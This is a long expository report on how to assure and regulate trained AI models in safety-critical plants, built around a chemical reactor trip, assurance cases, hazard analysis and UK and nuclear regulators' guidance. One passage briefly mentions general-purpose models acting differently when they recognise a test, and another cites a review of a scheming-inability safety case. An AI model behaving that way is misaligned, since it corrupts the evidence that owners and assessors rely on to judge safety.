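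If the guard is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", engineers can avoid multiplying the two systems' miss rates. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that the conventional trip's logic has no fault that could make it miss any demand. Even if a faulty version missed every demand that the model missed, the chance that both would miss a given demand would be at most the model's miss rate of 0.02 times 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. This calculation relies on a judgement about one simple device instead of an assumption about how the misses overlap. It still needs a sound estimate of the model's miss rate, and engineers have to account for hardware failures separately. It also fails if some runaways are too fast for the pressure limit, because the trip's logic is then known to be imperfect.

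### Adding a trip and blocking a trip

In the two-channel design, the model can trigger a trip but cannot prevent one. If it misses a runaway, the conventional trip still acts at the pressure limit. The pair therefore misses no more demands than the conventional trip alone, provided the model cannot interfere with the trip in some other way. Winther and Fredriksen require evidence that neither the AI nor its monitor can make the fallback fail, for example by taking processor time from it.

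The drawback is more spurious trips. A model that checks the reactor every second makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so even one false alarm in 10 million checks would stop production about three times a year. The developers could require several high estimates in a row before the model trips the reactor, but that would shorten the early warning.

An owner might instead want the model to prevent spurious trips by blocking the conventional trip when it judges a pressure spike harmless. A failure in either channel can then leave the reactor unprotected. If the model wrongly judges 2% of real demands harmless, the reactor is unprotected on 2% to 2.5% of demands, depending on how far the two channels' errors overlap. That is at least four times as often as with the conventional trip alone, and it lowers the safety function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. An AI channel that can only add trips can make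 the reactor safer even if nobody knows its exact miss rate, but one that can block a trip needs the same quality of evidence as the trip.

A compromise is to use two pressure limits. The model could block a trip at 8 bar but not at 10 bar, where the conventional trip would always act. The owner would claim a SIL only for the upper limit and would have to show that a trip at 10 bar still leaves enough time to prevent the accident.

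### Storing the known errors

A different kind of protection corrects a model's errors one by one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) tested this idea on systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. Designers calculate the best advice for every situation in advance and store it in a table. For ACAS X, the planned new generation, the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less memory, but one wrong answer could steer an aircraft towards another.

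A Safety Net combines a network with a small lookup table. After training, the team ran the network on every situation in the original table and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system would look in the small table first and use the network only if it found no entry. This corrects even a poor network, but a poor network needs a larger lookup table.

The team built Safety Nets for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The comparison in the last row of this table follows from the number of situations.

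| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the complete Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Size of a plain table with one byte per situation | About 2 MiB | About 35 MiB |

Both Safety Nets gave the right advice in every situation in the original tables, and both answered in under a tenth of a millisecond. The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare the Safety Nets' sizes with the 4 GiB for ACAS X, but their simplified systems cover far fewer situations, and a plain table of the advice for those systems would take less space. They estimate that better storage would shrink the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but engineers could also pack the plain table into about 17 MiB. A network might save memory in the full ACAS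 X, which has up to 10,000 times as many situations, but nobody has yet built a Safety Net of that size.

The method requires a finite list of situations and a known right answer for each. Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so the system rounds them to the nearest listed situation, and the guarantee does not cover the error from rounding.

The reactor example shows how narrow these conditions are. If the model used only four rounded readings, and a simulator could supply the right answer for all 100 million inputs, a table of yes-or-no answers would take 12.5 MB. The engineers could then leave out the network. If the model used a minute of readings, nobody could check every input. A Safety Net is useful between these extremes, where engineers can calculate the complete table but cannot fit it into the equipment. The Safety Net would also repeat any mistake in the simulator.

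### Whether a good monitor makes the AI unnecessary

The main objection to surrounding AI with conventional protection is that a monitor able to catch every dangerous error could do the AI's job itself. Adelard makes this point about both monitors and complete specifications. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that a model under very simple limits may just learn to imitate the limiter. Winther and Fredriksen accept that an output monitor also rejects good outputs that it cannot recognise as safe.

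The objection is correct when the monitor has to detect the same condition as the model. Suppose the trained trip's output indicates that no runaway is developing, and a monitor has to check whether that is true. A monitor that was always right would be a perfect runaway detector, and the owner could connect it directly to the valve.

It fails when the monitor has an easier task than the AI. The AI controller has to find the most productive combination of feed and cooling, but the limiter only has to check that the reactor holds less than 24 kilograms of unreacted feed. In many planning tasks, too, checking a plan is easier than finding a good one. An AI tool could propose 100 feed schedules for the next batch, and engineers could run each through a conventional simulation. If 97 were unsafe, they could still use the best of the other three. Adelard considers AI potentially justifiable for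 such tasks even with a very high failure rate, as long as the check is sound.

The objection also fails when the conventional protection is reliable but acts later or more crudely than the AI. A model that slows the feed ten minutes before a runaway can save the batch, while the pressure trip stops production, so the owner has a reason to use the model even if the trip would have prevented the accident.

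Fast runaways are the hardest case for this approach. Suppose the pressure trip acts too late in one runaway out of 50. If the model misses one of those runaways, no conventional channel can catch it. Adding the model is still worthwhile, because if it catches nine in ten of them, the share of runaways that nothing stops in time falls from 2% to 0.2%. But if the plant needs that improvement to reach a tolerable risk, the owner has to show that the model catches nine in ten, and the conventional equipment around it cannot provide that evidence.

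## Argue the safety of each system separately

If the reactor's owner relies on a trained model to catch fast runaways, an assessor has no published standard for how much evidence is enough. The owner can instead argue, with evidence, that this particular reactor is safe enough for its particular use, and ask an independent assessor to look for flaws in the argument. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind an assurance case, or a safety case if it deals only with safety.

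*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals and the company chooses how to meet them, but it must justify its choice. This suits technologies that change faster than committees can write rules.

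### An assurance case for the reactor

Suppose the owner keeps the conventional pressure trip and lets a trained model shut off the feed earlier. The pressure trip is too slow for 2% of runaways, and hardware failures defeat both channels in another 0.22%. If the owner wants fewer than 1% of runaways to go unstopped, the model has to catch at least 61% of those fast runaways. Its developers believe it catches more than 90%.

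KAN's *Safety in AI systems* explains how engineers build such a case. They start with a claim, such as that a product is safe, and state the premises it depends on, such as that the electrical hazard is under control. They then break each premise down in the same way until they reach claims they can support directly with test results or documents. They also write down their assumptions, such as that users are experienced. For the reactor, the top claim is that fewer than 1% of runaways will go unstopped, and it could depend on these four premises.

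| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The test runaways represent the fast runaways this reactor could have | Comparison with the hazard assessment, and laboratory experiments that check the simulator |
| Model | The model catches at least nine in ten fast runaways in time | It caught 940 of 1,000 simulated fast runaways that played no part in training |
| Monitor | The monitor shuts off the feed if conditions leave the range in which engineers tested the model | Trials with unlisted catalysts and faulty readings |
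| Operation | Staff keep the plant within the assumed conditions and retest the model after every change | Procedures, training records and a log of changes |

The assessor then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate the argument if true. One concerns the simulated data, because the simulator may treat the reactor's contents as perfectly mixed. If the real stirrer stops, unreacted feed can collect in one part of the vessel while a temperature probe in another part reads normal.

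If half of this reactor's fast runaways begin with a stopped stirrer, and the model misses all of those, it catches only 47% of fast runaways. About 1.3% of all runaways then go unstopped, and the top claim is false even though every test result is correct. The owner could run experiments with the stirrer off and retrain the model on the results. A conventional switch that shuts off the feed whenever the stirrer stops would be better, because the owner would no longer need the model to recognise that situation.

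### ExamAI's case against tables of measures

ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, considered whether committees could extend the tables in IEC 61508, which list software measures for each SIL, to cover machine learning. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, conclude that this would hardly work. A committee could write new tables for steps such as data collection and training, but at a given SIL, the new measures should be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary software. The standards contain no figure for how effective the existing measures are, because their numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures. A committee therefore could not establish whether 500 simulated runaways for each cause are as effective as a code review at SIL 2.

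Applying the numerical targets directly to AI doesn't work well either. A SIL 4 function may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, while Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks between one in 10 and one in 1,000. This objection is weaker than the one about missing benchmarks, because the figures date from 2022 and even then overlapped with the ranges for SIL 1 and SIL 2, where most of the reactor's difficulties arise.

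Adler and Klaes also point out that an auditor can check every document a standard requires without seeing an argument for why those documents show that a system is safe. The committee that wrote the standard made that argument implicitly and assumed that safety functions would be fairly simple. That assumption holds for a pressure trip but not for a robot that steers around people in a busy yard. Because nobody wrote the argument down, nobody can easily find the step that fails.

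ExamAI proposed a general structure that developers could adapt. They would first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and that the design limits the harm from the model's errors. They would then claim that they have reduced the model's failure probability as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability meets a target. The reactor's developers would need both claims, because they could do their best and still miss the target, or meet the target and still ignore an inexpensive improvement.

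The project also recommended attaching measurements to claims and assumptions once the system is in service. Runaways are too rare for these measurements to reveal much directly about missed ones, but the owner could count how often the stirrer stops and compare that with the assumption in the case.

Adler and Klaes presented the proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and bodies that deal with work safety and standards. The discussion brought out several difficulties:

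- Different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on a case, but there were no objective criteria for accepting one. An existing framework for such cases defined how to assess them but not when to approve them.
- Suppliers, manufacturers and operators have to build the case together, which conflicts with trade secrets. A supplier could promise that the model catches nine in ten fast runaways and keep the details private, but then the reactor's owner might never learn that the simulator assumes perfect mixing.
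- Working through a checklist takes less reasoning, so it can be faster and cheaper.
- Very few people have a strong background in both safety assurance and data science.

The project recommended places where companies could try the approach, support for organisations that help write standards, and a change of culture. Safety engineers would have to move beyond checklists, and AI developers would have to accept more rigour.

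Beining (2021), in *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*, a policy paper from the same project, suggests that an assurance case for each system could let companies start gaining experience with AI before a standard exists. Committees based the existing safety standards on years of such experience with machines. She finds assurance cases especially promising for extra protective functions that reduce a risk people currently accept, which would include a model added to a plant that runs with only a pressure trip.

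### The BIG argument and general-purpose models

Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a common structure for a whole safety case, called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Balanced means weighing safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, integrated means connecting the social and technical sides, and grounded means building on established safety practice.

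The structure has an ethical argument at the top. At the reactor, this argument would have to address how the company gains from higher production while workers and neighbours bear much of the risk. Below it is an argument about the whole system and its hazards, and below that are arguments about the individual models. For a model with one specific purpose, the York group uses its own method, AMLAS, which has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. KAN points out that AMLAS does not define "sufficiently safe", which is the gap ExamAI's numerical target was meant to fill.

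This structure can connect a hazard to the way developers train a model, as in a medical example. A model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm, and the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers gave the model information about the change in dose, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it. The share fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and a complete safety case would have to justify the difference.

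The BIG argument also has a separate part for general-purpose models, such as large language models. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues link this part to the argument for a specific purpose, because general evidence about a model cannot establish that it is safe in a particular plant. If the reactor's owner adapted a general-purpose model to predict runaways, the developer's tests of whether it helps people make weapons would not measure how often it missed them.

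Some general findings would still matter at the reactor. For example, a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test would undermine the owner's test results. In *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) list this kind of strategic behaviour, along with confident wrong guesses, among the barriers to assuring general-purpose models for narrow safety-critical uses. They suggest that small models built for one task may be easier to assure. A small model is also the natural choice for the reactor, where it only has to read a few instruments.

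*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a further weakness in safety cases for general-purpose models. Developers often start the case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers rely on careful decisions throughout the design, and testing is only one part of their argument. The criticism of AI developers is reasonable, but the reactor's owner cannot change how another company trained a general-purpose model, and may not be able to find out how it was done.

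### Adapting the usual hazard analysis

A case for the reactor will be incomplete if it omits a hazard such as the stopped stirrer. Process engineers have well-tested methods for finding hazards, and *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts four of them to AI. Chambers is a scientist at HSE, but the work does not represent HSE policy.

| Method | How it works | Adaptation for AI |
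|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A team goes through the plant part by part and applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to quantities such as flow | New guide words, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" |
| Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) | Engineers list the ways each component can fail and rank them by how serious they are | New failure modes, including contaminated training data and adversarial attacks |
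| Fault tree analysis | Engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it | Branches for failures of the algorithm and for failures with a shared cause |
| Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) | Engineers multiply the frequency of a triggering event by the probability that each independent protection fails | AI-based layers, with a check on whether they are independent |

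Chambers applied the methods to a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory and uses cameras and laser sensors to avoid people and obstacles. Using the guide word "misinterpretation", Chambers identified that the vehicle could mistake a shiny floor for open space. In the FMECA, Chambers scored each failure out of ten for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. Misreading the surroundings scored highest, at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. An adversarial attack had the maximum severity of 10 but scored only 160 overall because it was unlikely.

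The layer of protection analysis exposes a problem with the approach. Chambers assumed that once in ten years, drift causes a navigation error that could lead to a collision. Four layers could prevent the collision: software in the vehicle that detects abnormal behaviour, an operator who can take over remotely, a separate laser-based collision avoidance system, and an emergency stop button that an operator must press. The laser-based system fails one time in 100, and each of the others fails one time in 10. Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years.

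But the worksheet also notes that the abnormality detector may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. Without any credit for the detector, the estimate only just meets the target. The remote override and the stop button both depend on a person noticing the danger. If the same person operates both, the owner should count only one of these safeguards, and the estimate rises to one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate. The calculation assumes that the protection layers are independent, but Chambers concludes that engineers cannot assume this when AI is involved.

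The study covered only AI-related hazards, not hardware faults. It also did not compare its results with those of a team using the ordinary guide words, so there is no evidence yet that the new ones find more hazards. Chambers presents the method as an initial step that could suit simple AI systems. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, a 2022 paper, had already adapted HAZOP to machine-learned perception, with a road vehicle as its example. The idea is still attractive for process plants because their engineers already know the methods. A team that applied "misinterpretation" to the reactor's temperature reading would have a good chance of thinking of the stopped stirrer.

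Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, start from the safety barriers that a plant already has. They work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, which draws these barriers on a bow-tie diagram. A hazardous event is in the middle, with the barriers that prevent it on the left and the barriers that limit its consequences on the right. In their framework, AI can have three roles:

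- It can be a barrier itself, like the model that shuts off the reactor's feed.
- It can check the condition of other barriers, for example by detecting that the feed valve is becoming slow.
- It can support people in safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing the plant's condition when dozens of alarms sound at once.

For all three, Ringstad and colleagues consider technical weaknesses (such as drift), problems in how people work with the AI, and organisational problems. At the reactor, the company might have no budget for retraining the model, or operators might lose the skill to run a batch without it. A laboratory test of the model would not reveal either problem. The framework is useful as a list of what to consider at a particular plant, but the paper contains no worked case, and Ringstad and colleagues say practical tools still need to be specified.

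### How a persuasive case can hide a gap

Two competent assessors could disagree about the reactor's case, with one accepting the simulated runaways and the other insisting on more laboratory experiments. Herd et al. (2024) explain that safety arguments usually mix numbers with qualitative reasoning, so the remaining risk is not always clear and assessing it often depends on expert judgement. A case also tends to end in a yes-or-no claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the decision-maker still needs to know how likely that claim is to be true.

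Reviewing a case properly also takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers spent about four person-months on one AI developer's clearly presented case and found gaps that affected how the case could be used. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores whether language models could review assurance cases automatically. Automated review could ease the shortage of assessors, but a human or machine reviewer that sees only the document may not discover that the simulator leaves out stirrer failure.

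The most serious criticism of safety cases is that writing one can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues note that the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to this danger. They also acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them largely because the idea seems sensible.

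In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI assurance to go wrong in three main ways: engineers may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to communicate their claims to the public.

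They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from flawed requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Verification is one of the steps that machine learning makes difficult, so engineers who use a trained model lose much of their most dependable check and still face the problem of incomplete requirements.

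Bloomfield and Rushby propose several remedies, combined in a method called Assurance 2.0. Whoever writes a case records every defeater they can think of, and must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Someone also writes a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. At the reactor, a counter-case would give a second team a reason to search for causes of runaway that the simulator cannot represent.

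They also separate what engineers measured from what they need to know. The reactor's developers measured that the model caught 940 of 1,000 simulated runaways, but the owner needs to know that it will catch nine in ten real ones. The case must justify inferring the second claim from the first. Assessors then use confirmation theory to judge how much each piece of evidence should change their belief in a claim. The developers would have got the same 940 whether or not the model could recognise a stopped stirrer, so that result should not change the assessors' belief about whether it can.

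To be accepted, a case should have an argument in which each step follows logically from the claims beneath it, and the assessors should be unable to think of any new information that would change their conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to consider the people and organisations around the algorithm, and they repeat their earlier advice to use simple guards.

These remedies should make it much harder to write a case carelessly, but they still depend on people thinking of the doubts they need to record. This is the problem of the missing specification again, which a better form of argument can reduce but not remove.

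### A framework or a substitute for one

SILs give all assessors the same thresholds. If the hardware of a pressure trip has a PFD of 0.0022, assessors in Norway and Germany will both place it in the SIL 2 range. An assurance case gives them a common format, but no shared standard for deciding whether 940 simulated runaways are enough evidence. For now, arguing each case separately is a substitute for an agreed framework.

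Arguing the safety of each system separately could develop into an agreed framework if regulators and committees agreed on parts of the argument. KAN's article recommends that regulation concentrate on the claims at the top of a case, because detailed requirements lower down may not suit every system. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a library of reusable standard arguments, ideally approved in advance. One of these might set out what a developer must establish before treating simulated runaways as evidence about real ones.

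Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because safety cases are meant to let engineers argue from the circumstances of a particular system. Fixed rules are compatible with that purpose if they set the top claim and the questions engineers must answer in every safety case, but let them choose how to answer. For example, a regulator could require that the system stop more than 99% of runaways, and that engineers who rely on simulation explain what the simulator leaves out.

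An approved safety case would also need to stay up to date. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes studies in safety-critical fields where monitoring in service can lead to new evidence and a new safety evaluation.

Completed examples are in shortest supply. Adler and Klaes found in 2022 that manufacturing, mining and agriculture had almost completely neglected assurance cases in practice, and Habli and colleagues were still calling for case studies of real AI systems in 2025. If the reactor's owner published its case, the owner of a similar reactor could reuse the structure and the list of doubts, including the one about the stirrer, but not the test results.

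## What British and nuclear regulators ask for

In Britain, the reactor's owner would not have to wait for a new standard or somebody else's published case, because safety law there sets goals without prescribing how companies meet them. HSE describes the law this way in a 2026 statement of its approach to AI. Most of the legislation it enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, and HSE concludes that the law applies whatever technology a company uses, including AI.

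### The duty and its benchmark

The central duty is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949, a company may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In a prosecution, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

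Companies seldom argue this from first principles, because regulators usually compare a company's measures with accepted good practice. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes good practice as a common guide for decisions under goal-setting law. IEC 61511 is the benchmark for an SIS in a process plant. The standard is not law, but an owner who follows it for a conventional pressure trip can normally expect an inspector to accept the trip. An owner who takes a different approach has to show that it is at least as safe.

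IEC 61511 contains no method for judging a trained model, so the owner would have to build that part of the argument. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggest a starting point in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Their example is an AI system that advises the operators in a nuclear control room. No standard covers such a system, but there are standards for control rooms, for software and for classifying safety systems. The company would apply the standards that fit, list the gaps, and address each gap either by using AI techniques to learn how the model could fail or by adding conventional equipment that existing standards fully cover.

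For the chemical reactor with a trained trip, a gap analysis of this kind might look like the table below.

| Step in IEC 61511 | Can the owner apply it to the trained trip? | One way to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and risk assessment | Yes | No gap |
| PFD calculation for the hardware | Yes | No gap |
| Safety requirements specification | Only for the response time and the overall goal | Keep the fixed pressure trip as the fully specified function |
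| Validation | Only against those requirements | Test the model on simulated runaways, but claim no risk reduction for it |
| Control of modifications | Yes, but retraining can change any of the model's decisions | Repeat all the tests after each retraining |

The easiest way to fill the two most serious gaps is to keep the conventional trip and run the model beside it.

The duty can also be a reason to use AI. Suppose the pressure trip is too slow for 2% of runaways and a runaway begins once in ten years, so the vessel bursts from this cause about once in 500 years. If a burst would do harm valued at £50 million, the average loss is £100,000 a year. A model that caught nine in ten of these runaways would prevent £90,000 of that. If it cost £70,000 a year to run and keep validated, an inspector could reasonably ask why the owner had not installed it. Kindermann expected this situation, in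 which an engineer has to defend leaving AI out.

The owner would first have to consider simpler measures. If adding the feed more slowly removed the same risk for £40,000 a year, that would be the better choice, and nobody would have to estimate how many runaways a model misses. The case for the model also depends on it catching nine in ten fast runaways. If it caught only half, it would prevent £50,000 of harm a year, which is less than its cost, though not grossly so.

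### HSE's aim that AI should stop being novel

HSE expects benchmarks for AI to develop, and wants to reach a point where "AI risk is no longer novel" and companies manage it like any other risk. In the meantime, a company must assess the risk of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including the risk of cyber attack, and put appropriate controls in place.

The statement does not mention safety-instrumented systems or indicate how much evidence would be enough for a trained model. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. It is also helping to write international standards and has reviewed the main machinery safety standards for ways to support the safe use of AI and robotics.

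HSE's list of completed research includes "Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications", a study of sites with major accident hazards that was supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This may be the project that the institute calls SAFEHAZ, short for Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, SAFEHAZ was one of 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications for grants of up to £200,000. HSE's science centre leads it with the company Emlyn Square, and it is the only HSE project among the 20.

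However, the titles differ, and neither organisation says the two are the same. An earlier version of HSE's statement, from December 2025, describes the institute's money as funding a feasibility study of AI in net-zero technology supply chains. Neither body appears to have published any findings by December 2026. This is unfortunate for the reactor's owner, because no other British government research comes as close to addressing AI in process safety.

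HSE is also studying whether people in high-hazard industries lose skills when they leave part of their thinking to AI. In March 2026, Emlyn Square was surveying engineers and safety professionals for this project, ThinkSHARP (HSE, *Health and safety updates*, 2026). The results could help plants that count an operator's response to an alarm as one of their protections.

### What companies told HSE

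*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports 247 examples of companies using AI, which HSE's scientists collected from 14 sectors. Some came from a database to which HSE staff added cases they knew of. The other 150 came from an anonymous online survey that asked companies seven open questions and was advertised mainly on LinkedIn between August and November 2024. The team discarded another 47 entries that were duplicates, complaints about AI or wishes for the future.

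Software then sorted the descriptions into broad groups. About 26% concerned safety management, mostly writing documents such as risk assessments, and 21% (about 52) concerned the control of plant or equipment. But this second group includes driverless vehicles, robots and drones, and its examples came mainly from construction, transport and manufacturing. The paper does not report how many controlled a chemical process, or whether any formed part of a safety-instrumented function.

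The count is also approximate, because 16 of the 100 classifications the team checked were wrong. Most of these errors involved descriptions that covered several uses, which the software tended to leave in a category called "Other". That category contains a third of all the examples, so it may include more cases of plant control.

Some companies reported models that optimise a plant by changing its fill-level limits as conditions change and by watching for overpressure. At the chemical reactor, such a model could allow more unreacted feed into the vessel than the hazard assessment assumed. The owner might regard the model as a production tool and never ask a functional safety engineer to review it.

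Companies described many kinds of assurance, including human approval of important outputs, testing before use, regular audits and separate safety systems without AI. Chambers and colleagues report no measured failure rates. Some respondents cited independent reviewers, some of whom worked elsewhere in the same company. Others cited adherence to ISO/IEC TR 5469, although it contains no requirements to meet. In one published example, a company used a language model to write safety documents with a stated accuracy above 90%. The example's entry for assurance is "N/A", although managers checked the documents and the company kept the tool away from high-risk operations.

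Respondents volunteered to report on their own companies, their knowledge of AI varied widely, and nobody checked the systems they described. They gave the type of AI as unknown in between 6% and 11% of answers in the broad groups, and in almost a quarter of those for computer vision. The survey is therefore good evidence that certain uses exist, but not of how common or safe they are.

The database may be more useful than the percentages. HSE staff are still adding to it, and an inspector who comes across an unfamiliar application can search for similar ones. If the entries included test results and failures, the database could help establish what good practice is.

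### The three nuclear regulators' paper

Nuclear regulators have gone further than HSE in describing what an AI component would have to achieve. ONR (2024) explained how its approach fits the British government's five principles for regulating AI, which include safety, transparency and accountability, but those principles are too general for judging whether a trip is reliable enough. The joint paper that ONR published with the Canadian and American regulators in September 2024 is more specific.

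It rates each use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. A tool that helps design a safety system could cause serious harm through an unnoticed error, but engineers have time to check its output. A failure of an AI protection algorithm could also cause serious harm, and there is little or no time to check its output. In that case, the regulators write, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to deal with its failures. The chemical reactor's trained trip would belong in the same category.

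CNSC, ONR and NRC state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They therefore consider it difficult to trust such a component with a function at any level of integrity, and suggest that the rest of the system may have to provide the integrity. Taken literally, the quoted statement is too strong, because a developer can estimate a miss rate from test cases, even if no accepted method shows that those cases represent the plant.

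The paper also advises engineers to use the simplest technology that will do the job, and accepts that this will sometimes rule AI out. It is more encouraging about AI where a failure would be tolerable. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might occasionally make a mistake, but it would spare workers a dose of radiation every day.

The paper also gives a nuclear example of AI that increases demands on a protection system without acting on it directly. A model analyses a power station's turbine records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor.

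The three regulators say their paper contains neither requirements nor guidance. If one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still carry out their own assessments. They did not expect agreed standards for AI in nuclear plants soon, and recommended existing nuclear standards as a starting point.

### The regulatory sandbox

ONR has since tried to work out what good evidence would look like by studying particular uses with the companies that want them. In 2023, it and the Environment Agency piloted a regulatory sandbox on two uses of AI. In a sandbox, regulators and companies discuss a proposed technology in detail before anyone applies for permission to use it. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes the pilot as the first sandbox in nuclear regulation anywhere. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*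 quotes the regulators' finding that there was little established good practice to use as a benchmark.

A second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with a government grant of £261,028, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. The participants, including HSE, wrote mock assurance cases around three claims: the requirements are defined well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them.

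One use was weld inspection, in which a trained model examines X-ray images, flags those that show unacceptable defects and clears the rest. A qualified radiographer reviews every flagged image but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is a 90% probability of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard.

A developer can test directly whether a model meets this target. Suppose the model correctly flags 29 images of representative defects in a row. A model that caught only 90% of defects would do that less than 5% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, so the result meets the target. Finding enough images is hard because good manufacturing produces few defects. ONR suggests that developers consider using artificial images or images from other applications.

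Like the weld inspectors, the chemical reactor's owner has a numerical target. A SIL 2 trip may fail on no more than one demand in 100, while the inspectors' target allows ten times as many misses. The inspectors already agree on what to count, but nobody has agreed on which simulated runaways would fairly test a trip that uses a trained model.

The other use concerned nuclear waste. In one version, a model picks out items for separate storage, and a conventional gamma-ray detector then checks those items. The model currently detects about 80% of the items that need separate storage, whereas the existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category. The owners want to work faster without misclassifying any waste, so the model has to improve or other checks have to find what it misses. In another version, a model estimates from video how runny a sludge is and advises staff how far to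 fill a container. The initial aim is for the model to be right about at least two in three drops of sludge, and qualified staff make the final decision.

ONR reports that the participants found no fundamental reason these concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. It also says the project confirmed the advantage of goal-setting law over rules-based regimes, in which laws and standards need time to mature. The project is weak evidence for that advantage because it did not compare the same proposal under two regimes, and neither use was an automatic protection system. ONR notes that in some cases the model played only a minor role and other steps partly made up for its failures. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

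The discussions produced some practical advice for companies that buy AI. The site operator remains legally accountable even if a supplier built the model, so it needs staff who can judge the supplier's evidence. Such people are scarce in the nuclear industry. Suppliers may regard training data and test results as their property, so the chemical reactor's owner would benefit from agreeing on access to them before signing a contract.

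Like the annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469, ONR advises owners to decide in advance which tests each type of change requires. For the chemical reactor, replacing a transmitter with an identical one might need only a short check, while retraining the model would need the full set of tests.

### The route map

ONR also commissioned Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which sets out three overlapping phases of work. The first phase, lasting one to two years, is to identify what is missing. In the second, which could take up to five years, ONR would update its principles and guidance and accept the first AI systems for functions that need only low integrity. More critical systems would follow in the third phase, within three to ten years. The first version of the plan dates from 2021, and Adelard thinks the industry is still early in the first phase.

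The route map also sorts uses of AI into four groups, so that companies can begin with those that are easiest to justify.

| Group | Example from the route map or the chemical reactor |
|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| Some safety risk, which the surrounding system can limit | A model can trip the plant, with a conventional system or an operator as backup |
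| Some safety risk that is hard to limit, but failure is tolerable | A neural network controls a system that has a safe state, and a simpler model can veto its decisions |
| Safety-critical, with tight restrictions on the AI | A trained model is the only protection against fast runaways |

The second group includes a trained model beside a conventional trip, which is the arrangement that suits the chemical reactor best. Adelard points out that even this model needs some assurance, because false alarms would shut the plant down. The fourth group is the most difficult because an owner would have to show that the model reduces risk overall.

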